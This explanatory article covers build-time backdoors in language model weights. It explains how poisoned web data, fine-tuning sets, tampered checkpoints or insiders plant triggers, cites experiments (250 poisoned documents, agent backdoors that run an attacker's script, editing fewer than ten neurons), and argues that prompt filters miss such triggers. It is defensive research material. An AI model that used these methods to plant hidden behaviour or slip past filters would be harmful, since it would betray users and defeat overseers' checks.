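# Why Backdoors Built into Model Weights Get Past Runtime Defenses

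## What is a build-time backdoor, and how does it differ from a runtime attack?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behavior, stored in the model's weights, that appears only under a condition an attacker chose in advance. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers set by training that determine how a model turns input into output. On ordinary inputs, a backdoored model behaves much like a clean copy, but when the condition holds, it might leak a secret or write code with a security flaw. Researchers call the condition the trigger and the resulting behavior the payload. The trigger might be a phrase, a topic, a date or a style of writing.

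Build-time backdoors are a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. The better-known attacks in that field are jailbreaks, in which a user persuades a chatbot to do something it would normally refuse. A jailbreak is a runtime attack because it happens while the model is in service, whereas a build-time backdoor is already in place before the first user types anything.

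### The life of a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean training data, much of it from the internet. In pretraining, they train the model on that data, adjusting its weights over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then shapes the base model with smaller sets of examples and feedback on its answers. In system integration, developers wrap the model in software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and GPT-5 was one of the models inside it. Developers then release it. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them for anyone to download, convert and retrain. The last stage is monitoring and updating,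 often through more fine-tuning, so a released model keeps returning to earlier stages.

Build time covers everything that happens to the model before it serves users: data collection, training, fine-tuning, editing, conversion and distribution. Runtime is when the finished model receives and answers prompts.

Prompt filters, rate limits and output classifiers all work at runtime, after the model's weights are final. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can make in a given time, typically applies first. A prompt filter then checks the input and can block it before the model answers. If the model replies, an output classifier, which is a separate model, reads the reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies content filters as monitoring and control, separately from the safeguards it describes as "baked into" the parameters. It rates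 the filters very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks.

The people who run the filters may also know little about how the weights were produced. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that different organizations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building for a generative model.

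### A coding assistant with one unlucky customer

Suppose a vendor sells the same coding assistant to several hundred companies. It writes sound code for nearly all of them. In the projects of one customer, a payments firm, it sometimes writes code that runs and passes its tests but contains a weakness that an intruder could use later. The trigger is whatever identifies a project as the payments firm's, and the payload is the weak code. No attacker has to be online when this happens, because the firm's own programmers activate the backdoor through their normal work.

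*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) tested build-time attacks on an earlier generation of coding assistants, which suggested how to finish a line. One test used ECB, an encryption mode that leaks patterns because it encrypts each block of data separately. In a completer built on GPT-2, the attack raised the probability that ECB was the top suggestion for an encryption setting from 0% to 73% inside the targeted repository (a project's store of code). In other repositories, ECB was almost never the top suggestion. The attack involved no access to the completer or its users' input once it was in use. These completers offered a few tokens at a time, so an assistant that writes whole programs presumably gives a payload more room.

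### The backdoor as a conditional policy

A policy, in the technical sense, gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, defines a latent backdoor as a policy with two branches. With $s$ for the situation the system is in, the definition reads:

$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1, \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0. \end{cases}$$

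The left side is the probability that a system with weights $\theta$ produces $a$, which may be an answer or an action such as running a command. The bar means "given", and the situation $s$ has four parts:

- $x$ is the current conversation.
- $e$ is the environment, such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents.
- $m$ is persistent memory or configuration.
- $h$ is the state and policy of the harness, the software that prepares the model's context and carries out its tool calls.

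$T$ is the trigger predicate, a function of $s$ that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The branch $p_{\text{mal}}$ is the attacker's behavior, and $p_{\text{benign}}$ is the normal behavior. For the coding assistant, $x$ is the programmer's request and $e$ includes the open project files. $T$ equals 1 when those files belong to the payments firm, and $p_{\text{mal}}$ gives extra probability to weak code.

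According to Matsuoka, the attacker wants the payload to succeed when $T=1$, the model to stay useful when $T=0$, and accidental activations to be rare. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a paper on defenses, explicitly includes concealment in the attacker's objective, which is for the behavior to go undetected in standard evaluation and still be available after deployment.

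Real backdoors don't follow the formula exactly. Even when $T=1$, the payload may appear only some of the time, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which it appears. The boundary of $T$ is also blurry. In backdoor detection research published in February 2026, Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too.

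The range of things $T$ can depend on matters more to defenders. Matsuoka's list of demonstrated and plausible triggers includes natural combinations of topics, content that a tool returns, and state that builds up over several turns of conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Matsuoka points out that testing a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) in a chat window therefore cannot certify it for use inside a different harness. A tester who chats with the coding assistant and never opens the payments firm's files will only sample from $p_{\text{benign}}$.

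The formula does not specify where the rule is stored. In a weight backdoor, it is stored mainly in $\theta$. An implant in memory or in the harness can produce the same behavior through $m$, $e$ or $h$ while $\theta$ stays clean. Here, "backdoor" on its own means a weight backdoor.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than modern neural networks. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a backdoor in a compiler, the program that turns source code into the binary a machine runs. He first changed the compiler so that the UNIX login command it produced would also accept a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that recognized when the compiler was compiling itself and put both changes into the new binary. Once he had compiled the compiler with both changes, he could delete them from the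 source, and the binary would keep inserting them into new versions of the compiler with "no trace in source anywhere".

Thompson concluded that reading source code cannot protect anyone who relies on an untrusted tool to process it. Weights pose the same problem, and arguably a worse one. A binary at least has source code to compare it with, but nobody wrote the weights line by line, and they have no readable original. Schuster and colleagues add that developers can usually trace a line of production code to a named person and a review, but typically keep no such history for weight files. Unlike Thompson's Trojan, which copied itself into each new compiler, a weight backdoor does not have to copy itself.

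*You Are the Trigger* credits Geigel, in 2013, with the first hidden Trojan in a neural network. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) defined the threat to a user who pays someone else to train a model or downloads one ready-made. The user holds back a set of validation images and accepts the model only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold $a^*$. A function $\mathcal{P}$ maps each input to 1 if it contains the trigger and to 0 otherwise. The attacker must deliver a model that meets $a^*$ and gives a different answer from an honestly trained model on every input with $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$. Validation does not detect the backdoor because the held-back images do not contain the trigger.

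Gu and colleagues built a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. The backdoor lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored classifier to recognize Swedish signs, and its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Matsuoka's $T$ is in effect their $\mathcal{P}$ with more arguments, because an agent takes in much more than one image. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on backdoor detection, describes how payloads have grown from simple misclassification to jailbreaking language models or making them write vulnerable code.

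### Instructions in the input, or only a key

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's primary user uses prompts to try to get around restrictions on the model's output. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines its own trusted instructions with untrusted text, which can come from the user or from a web page or email that the model retrieves. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the root cause is that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

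Both attacks work on a clean model, so everything malicious has to travel in the input. Attackers can disguise it. The *International AI Safety Report* describes harmful requests in Morse code, requests in languages that are scarce in training data, and tasks that users break into innocuous steps. But the model must still be able to recover the request from the text, and a good enough filter could in principle recover it too. This argument is weaker when a task is split across conversations, because no single prompt contains the whole task, though every piece still passes through the input.

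A backdoor removes the constraint because the malicious instructions went into the weights at build time. The input only has to contain a trigger, something that makes $T$ equal 1, and the trigger need not resemble the payload in meaning. Matsuoka stresses that implant and trigger are separate objects, and that a trigger may do nothing in a system without the implant. In principle, though rarely in practice, one could therefore tell a backdoor from a jailbreak by sending the same input to a clean copy of the model. A jailbreak might still work on the clean copy, while the payments firm's project files would produce ordinary, sound code.

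One party may plant the backdoor, another may set it off much later, and a third may profit. In the coding example, the victim sets it off.

Some backdoors more closely resemble runtime attacks. NIST mentions triggers that act as a universal jailbreak, a word or phrase that makes the model comply with whatever request comes with it. The attacker still has to put the harmful request where a prompt filter can read it, and the answer still has to pass the output classifier. Runtime defenses therefore have many more signs of an attack to detect than in the coding example, where the prompt contains no harmful request and the answer looks like any other code.

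### What else gets called a backdoor

Several other attacks can produce similar damage, and people often confuse them, but the repairs differ. Most of the last column below follows Matsuoka's account of what a defender must reset after each kind of compromise.

| Attack | Where the malicious part sits | Are the weights clean? | How a defender removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The weights, or an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes a larger model's behavior) | No | Replace them with a known-good copy |
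| Jailbreak or prompt injection | The current input | Yes | Clear the context and quarantine the source |
| Adversarial example | A slightly altered input | Yes | Discard the input |
| Malware in a model file | Code that runs when the file loads | Usually | Rebuild the software and change every credential it could reach |
| Altered chat template | A formatting program that ships with the weights | Yes | Reinstall from a trusted copy |
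| Implant in agent memory | Stored notes, documents or past experience | Yes | Rebuild the memory from records of known origin |

The attack most similar to a backdoor is the adversarial example, an input that closely resembles a normal one but makes a model give the wrong answer. Gu and colleagues call adversarial examples "bugs in non-malicious models" because the attacker looks for a weakness that training produced by accident. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the weakness first and makes the model learn it. Gu and colleagues also expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were cured, because neural networks are designed to recognize properties of inputs and treat those inputs specially. The model learns the payments firm's trigger as it learns any other pattern, such as the cues that distinguish Python from Java.

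Malware in model files is a more familiar problem. Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the file, and ordinary malware scanning is the first defense. A scanner that looks for executable code won't find a backdoor, which consists of numbers like all the others in the file. The table includes the word "usually" because researchers have also hidden malware inside the weights themselves, using them only for storage, without changing how the model behaves, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) mention in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

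Fogel and colleagues study the reverse case, in which behavior changes but the weights do not. A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact format a model expects, and it often ships in the same file as the weights. An altered template can insert hidden instructions into the prompt when a trigger appears. Across eighteen models, triggered templates cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%, with no measurable loss on ordinary inputs. An audit of the weights alone would find nothing wrong with any of these models. Fogel and colleagues also judge that input-layer defenses can reach the payload of a direct prompt injection, but not that of a template backdoor or of training-time poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from). They did not test this experimentally for training-time poisoning and instead reason from how the attack works, but their judgment agrees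 with the argument about keys and instructions.

Implants in an agent's memory, plugins or settings also leave the weights clean, and they can stay inactive until triggered, like a weight backdoor. Replacing the model does not remove them, so a company that suspects its coding assistant has to check these places as well as the weights. There may be no implant at all, since, as Matsuoka remarks, the provider of a hosted service can keep customers' prompts without a backdoor.

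### How NIST divides the attacks

Timing is one of the main ways NIST's taxonomy classifies attacks, both on predictive systems such as image classifiers and on generative ones such as chatbots. Training-time attacks include data poisoning, in which the attacker controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. Deployment-time attacks include adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

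NIST also classifies attackers by what they can control, which bears more directly on the three runtime defenses. A jailbreak requires query access, the ability to send prompts. Indirect prompt injection requires control of a resource the model reads at runtime. Planting a backdoor requires control of training data or the model itself. Rate limits restrict how many prompts a user can send, and prompt filters screen those prompts, but whoever planted the backdoor in the coding assistant may never have had an account with the vendor.

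## How does a backdoor get into the weights, and what does it cost?

Whoever planted the backdoor in the coding assistant had to change its weights, or something that shaped them before release. An attacker can do this in four main places: the public web text used for pretraining, the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the checkpoint or adapter file, and the developer's own organization. Planting text on the public web requires hardly any access, but it gives the attacker little control over the result. Working from inside the developer gives far more control, but that access is harder to get.

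A backdoor can come from the original developer, but Matsuoka also lists people who fine-tune a released model, publish an adapter for it, merge it with another model, compress it or run the service that distributes it.

### Public web data

No single party controls this data. Site owners and their users decide what a page contains, and the model's developer decides which pages to collect and keep. An attacker only has to publish text where a crawler, a program that collects web pages, will find it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who can only add text to the training data and doesn't know the model's architecture or training recipe. In practice, such an attacker can't be sure that the text will get past the developer's filters.

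Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether anyone could alter enough of this data in practice in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). One weakness they found was that curators distributed large image datasets as lists of web addresses, whose content can change after the curators have checked it. According to a survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could use this weakness to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. For text, Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), cite the Carlini team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, the word fragments that language models process. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining.

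The $60 figure is for one image dataset in 2023, so it is a poor guide to current costs. The estimate of how much text an attacker needs has changed more since then. Earlier pretraining experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents could be enough. Hu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can enter realistic web-crawl pipelines.

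### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

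The model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose this payload because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can only be measured after fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

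With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the increase in perplexity was above 200. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the 13-billion-parameter model the poisoned share of the training data was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens. The attack worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, and they learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents. It probably also matters that clean text rarely contains the trigger, so little of it teaches the model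 to respond differently to the trigger.

A second set of experiments used a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and a different payload, in which the model switched from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

When the team continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the language-switching backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusions about the cause. They suggest that enough clean training may remove backdoors in some settings.

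The finding that 250 samples can poison a model may not hold for frontier models. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are orders of magnitude larger, as Hu and colleagues note. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, while the experiments went up to about 40, and only for the smaller models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, nonetheless takes the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. Souly and colleagues are inconsistent about how far their result extends. They write in their discussion that attacks become easier as models grow, but in their abstract they write only that poisoning "may be easier for large models than previously believed".

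The team also did not put the pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they call earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it inconclusive. They tested only simple payloads and leave open whether a more complex behavior, such as an agent taking malicious actions in a particular context, would need more poisoned data.

### What a more useful payload takes

Hu and colleagues tested such a behavior a year later. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it.

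After clean post-training, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model still had an attack success rate of 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with another. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the payload, so a single attempt would succeed less often. With the more effective trigger, the rate rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, but say confirming this would take a larger training budget than theirs.

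This attack used far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried a poisoning rate 200 times lower than the 0.1% in their main experiments. The lower rate came to 2,500 documents, so the main experiments must have used around 500,000. The run with 2,500 documents used the less effective trigger, and the payload appeared on 1.4% of prompts, versus 20.0% in the comparable run at 0.1%.

| Experiment | Payload | Largest model | Poisoned documents | Result |
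|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 13 billion parameters | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 13 billion parameters | 250 | Worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's script | 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |
| Hu and colleagues | Running an attacker's script | 4 billion parameters | About 500,000 | 10.5% or 92.7% of prompts, depending on the trigger |

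The rows are not directly comparable because Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining, while these results from Hu and colleagues come after several more stages of clean training. Still, 250 documents seems to be the amount needed for a very simple payload. Hijacking an agent reliably took much more poison, at least with the methods that Hu and colleagues tried. Half a million short documents is a lot to produce, but a language model can write them, as one did in these experiments.

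### Fine-tuning data

The developer normally controls this data, but often doesn't produce all of it. Contractors write examples, and smaller teams download public datasets. Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents using websites, so anyone who controls one of those websites may be able to influence the recordings. An attacker therefore needs to be one of the contributors, or to supply a dataset that the developer decides to use.

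Researchers disagree about how exposed post-training is. Hu and colleagues describe post-training data as usually private and safe. Souly and colleagues warn that an adversary could infiltrate the contractors, but add that how practical this is has been studied less than poisoning the web.

If an attacker can poison the fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, including those with a similar-looking phrase.

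They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A model fine-tuned this way normally serves only the customer who ordered it, so the likely victim would be a company that unknowingly uploads a poisoned training set.

In Microsoft's work on coding agents, *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine, and other malicious activity. They call these post-training supply-chain attacks. A team that starts from a clean base model but downloads its fine-tuning data therefore has reason to doubt that post-training is safe.

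### A tampered checkpoint or adapter

An attacker can distribute a backdoored model by publishing a new model file and waiting for people to adopt it. This is usually easier than breaking into a hosting platform and replacing a trusted file. According to *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on hidden tool calls in open-weight agents, anyone can upload fine-tuned weights or adapters to public repositories such as Hugging Face or Ollama, and users routinely choose among them by reported benchmark scores.

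Unlike someone who posts text on the web, this attacker has full control over the training data and the training procedure. The attacker can also test the finished file before uploading it, so they don't have to guess whether the poison reached the model or survived later training. Their main difficulty is persuading people to use the file. The attacker in *SilentCall* does not control the user's prompts, the environment the model runs in or the user's monitoring.

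Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in a neural network, could turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent", another name for a backdoored model. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) also reports that the technique requires no retraining. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on an agent model with eight billion parameters. The agent worked normally on a server for three turns. When the trigger appeared, it told the terminal to download and run an external script.

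The attacker may not need much expertise either. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the Microsoft researcher behind the technique, told Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. According to TechRadar, the agent worked out much of the method by itself. But the attacker needs direct access to the weights, and a defender who has the original file can find the edit by comparing it with the altered one.

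### Insiders

An insider already has permission to access the data, the training code or the weights. An outsider who has stolen an employee's credentials has much the same access. Matsuoka argues that the original developer has unusually broad power to plant a backdoor because it controls training, checkpoints, evaluation and provenance (the record of where data and weights came from). A well-placed employee may therefore be able to alter both the weights and the evidence of the change.

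Banerjee and Aarne count insiders among the four main threats, along with nation-states, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents. They open their report with a fictional attack, set in 2028, that combines two of the routes above. Intelligence officers trick staff at an AI company into giving up their credentials, study how the company filters its training data, and then plant poisoned data in public code repositories. The stolen access removes much of the guesswork from an attack through the public web.

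It is hard to estimate how much effort this route takes. Researchers can count poisoned documents in an experiment, but how hard it is to corrupt an employee or steal an account depends on a company's hiring, access controls and logs. Those vary between companies, and outsiders rarely see them.

### One compromise, many targets

All of this can be expensive compared with typing a jailbreak into a chatbot. A build-time attack may still be the better bargain for an attacker with many targets. Suppose the attacker wants to reach $n$ organizations. A runtime attacker pays a cost $c$ for each, to find a way in and get past its defenses. A build-time attacker pays a fixed cost $F$ to plant the backdoor, plus a cost $t$ to get the trigger to each organization. The backdoor is cheaper when

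$$F + nt < nc, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad n > \frac{F}{c-t},$$

provided that $t$ is less than $c$. When victims supply the trigger through their own work, as the payments firm does, $t$ is zero. The attacker then pays $F$ once and nothing for each extra victim.

When a vendor serves several hundred companies with copies of the same checkpoint, a backdoor in that checkpoint is in every copy. Models derived from the checkpoint can inherit it too. Matsuoka notes that an implant in the weights travels with the file and may persist through later fine-tuning or conversion. Hu and colleagues point out that their attacker could also change the payload at any time by rewriting the script on the server, without touching the model again.

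Banerjee and Aarne apply this argument to software. In their scenario, an intelligence service has spent years breaking into systems one at a time, and defenders have patched many of the security holes. Once a few coding agents write most new software, the service can reach far more of it by subverting one model.

The formula leaves out several things that favor the defender. Further training can weaken a backdoor, as the language-switching experiment showed, so inheritance is not guaranteed. Once one customer finds the backdoor, the vendor can replace the checkpoint for everyone, and the attacker loses all $n$ targets at the same time. A backdoor that activates at many companies is also harder to conceal, because more people have a chance to notice it. The formula also ignores the reuse of runtime attacks, since a jailbreak that works on one account often works on others until the provider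 blocks it.

### Did someone backdoor DeepSeek R1?

The experiments above show what researchers can do to models they control. There is much less evidence about real attacks, and the best-known claim is about R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) describes what it calls a real-world case of data poisoning involving R1. Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, kept a public GitHub repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. A short prompt asked R1 to research what Pliny wrote about freeing models from their restrictions and then free itself the same way, and R1 complied. Figueroa and Pliny say the prompt did not rely on a live internet connection, and they conclude that R1 learned the jailbreaks from the repository during training. They also cite a July 2024 prediction that poisoned text would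 take about six months to affect new models.

Their evidence is that the prompt worked. They present no record of R1's training data, no comparison of weights and no test on a similar model that had never seen the repository. At least three explanations fit:

- R1 learned a backdoor from the repository.
- R1 knew in general terms what jailbroken answers look like, and the prompt was an ordinary jailbreak that used this knowledge.
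- R1 retrieved Pliny's text from the web while answering, despite what the two believed.

Retrieval is a serious possibility because Pliny said another jailbreak from about the same time worked that way. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* quotes Pliny's account of that attack, which targeted Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The account describes prompt injection rather than a backdoor, since Pliny said the attack used the model's search tool to bring in instructions that Pliny had placed on the internet months earlier.

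DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone can rule out retrieval by running the prompt on a machine with no network connection. Replacing Pliny's name with an invented one would help distinguish the other two explanations. If the prompt still worked, Pliny's repository would probably have little to do with it. If it stopped working, R1 had presumably learned something about Pliny, though perhaps only from public discussion of jailbreaks.

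Even proof that DeepSeek trained on the repository would not settle whether this was a backdoor, because all training data changes the weights to some degree. A backdoor needs only a key, whereas this prompt includes an explicit request for the desired output. On the published evidence, the episode looks more like a jailbreak, perhaps one that training data made easier. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless write that Pliny "successfully backdoored DeepSeek R1", citing only the post by Figueroa and Pliny.

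### The record of real incidents

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks by level. Level A is a controlled experiment in which researchers build an attack and measure it. Level B is security-relevant behavior in a real system or released model, without proof of malicious intent. Level C is a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, and level D is a hypothesis. By these definitions, the work of Souly, Hu and their colleagues is level A, and the R1 episode is level B at most.

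Matsuoka found no publicly documented case of a complete dormant-implant attack in evidence up to August 5, 2026. For an attack to count as complete, someone must plant a dormant rule in the weights, memory or software of many agents, and the rule must last until a trigger arrives. The agents must then have the authority to do serious damage, and containment and recovery must fail. Separate confirmed incidents have each covered part of this sequence, but Matsuoka warns against adding them together and treating the result as a confirmed complete attack.

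Similarly, no cases of real abuse of the neuron-editing technique had been observed three months later, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news report *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다*.

The lack of public cases is weaker evidence of safety than it might appear. Banerjee suspects survivorship bias in what is known about AI sabotage, with the most successful operations going unheard of because victims don't like to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one. The same reasoning applies to backdoors, although it can't show that any hidden cases exist. Matsuoka's standard would also exclude some quieter attacks. If a coding assistant occasionally wrote weak code for one payments firm, that would not count as large-scale destruction, and the firm might mistake each flaw for an ordinary bug.

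## Why does a prompt filter miss the trigger?

When a programmer at the payments firm asks the coding assistant for help, the vendor's prompt filter receives an ordinary request about code and lets it through, and the backdoor activates. The filter is working as designed, because developers build prompt filters to recognize attacks on a clean model, and this request doesn't resemble one.

### What prompt filters look for

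Some filters look for requests for dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the system Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, the input filter was a language model fine-tuned to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Anthropic trained it on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is acceptable. The team set the threshold so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The newest system flags 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic.

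Other filters look for known attack methods, whatever the attacker is asking for. Meta's *Prompt Guard* covers jailbreaks and prompt injections. Microsoft's catalog page *Prompt Guard 86M* lists the training data for a small early version. The harmless examples were web text, user prompts and instructions. The malicious ones came from public collections of jailbreaks and injections, synthetic injections written by Meta, and Meta's attempts to break earlier versions. A filter trained this way can recognize attacks that resemble past ones.

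A third approach needs no examples of attacks, because it looks for improbable text. The developer takes an ordinary language model and computes the perplexity of the prompt. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The filter blocks prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested this against jailbreaks that end in a string of gibberish, which an automated search had found. One version of the filter wrongly flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web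 addresses and math naturally have high perplexity, so a coding assistant is a poor place for such a filter.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against relying on these filters has three premises:

1. A prompt filter's decision depends on the content of the input.
2. The link between a trigger and its payload exists only in the backdoored weights.
3. Apart from that link, nothing about the triggered input looks wrong.

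If all three are true, a filter that doesn't know the trigger has no reason to block it. Let $F=1$ mean that the filter blocks a prompt and, as before, let $T=1$ mean that the trigger is present. If nothing the filter measures is related to the trigger, then

$$P(F=1 \mid T=1) = P(F=1 \mid T=0) = \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks. The filter will still stop a triggered prompt occasionally, but only as often as it stops any other prompt.

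Most filters base their decision only on content, and many of them read less content than the model does. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word that the model writes in an earlier answer, so it never has to appear in a user's message. A coding assistant also reads project files and tool output, which a filter on the chat box may not cover.

A filter may read the whole prompt and still detect less in it than the model does. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a codebase and told the model to put them together. Each piece looked harmless, and Anthropic's earlier input filter let some of these prompts through. That model had no backdoor. A backdoor widens this gap between filter and model because the information the filter lacks is stored in the model's weights rather than in the prompt.

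Anthropic's newest system is a partial exception because its decisions depend partly on the model's weights. It includes a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. But Anthropic trained the probe on conversations labeled harmful or harmless, so there is no particular reason to expect it to react to a trigger in a request for ordinary code.

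The link between the trigger and the behavior it sets off is stored in the model's weights. The attacker also knows the link, and any surviving copy of the poisoned data contains evidence of it, but a filter normally has access to neither. The filter's own weights might contain the link too, because developers often make filters by fine-tuning language models, as Anthropic did with its Claude Haiku models. This could happen if the filter and the model it protects both descend from a poisoned checkpoint, or if both were trained on the same poisoned web text. It probably wouldn't help the filter catch the trigger, since learning to block weapons requests doesn't teach a filter to block an unrelated trigger. It could hurt if the backdoor interfered with the filter's decisions.

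The weakest premise is that the triggered input otherwise looks normal, because that depends on the trigger. Some triggers are odd enough for a filter to flag without information about what they do.

### Triggers from easy to hard

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by whether they respond to one fixed trigger, to several that must all appear together, or to a condition such as topic, meaning, sentence structure or style. It calls the last type "triggerless", although the condition is still a trigger in the sense used here. Whether a filter catches a trigger depends mostly on how much the trigger stands out from ordinary use.

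A rare string is the easiest trigger to catch, because both people and language models can detect a meaningless cluster of letters in the middle of a sentence.

A trigger that is an ordinary phrase is harder for a filter to catch, because every word in it is common and only its position is unusual. A trigger that combines several pieces is harder still for a filter that examines one piece at a time, since each piece may be harmless alone and appear often in normal prompts.

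When the trigger is a topic, even its position in the prompt is normal. Chen and colleagues cite an attack triggered by any instruction about a particular politician. A classifier could easily recognize that topic, but nothing about it would indicate danger, and refusing to discuss a well-known politician would annoy many innocent users. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes backdoors that an attacker triggers from those that users trigger themselves with common words. In the second case, the users are the victims, like the programmers at the payments firm.

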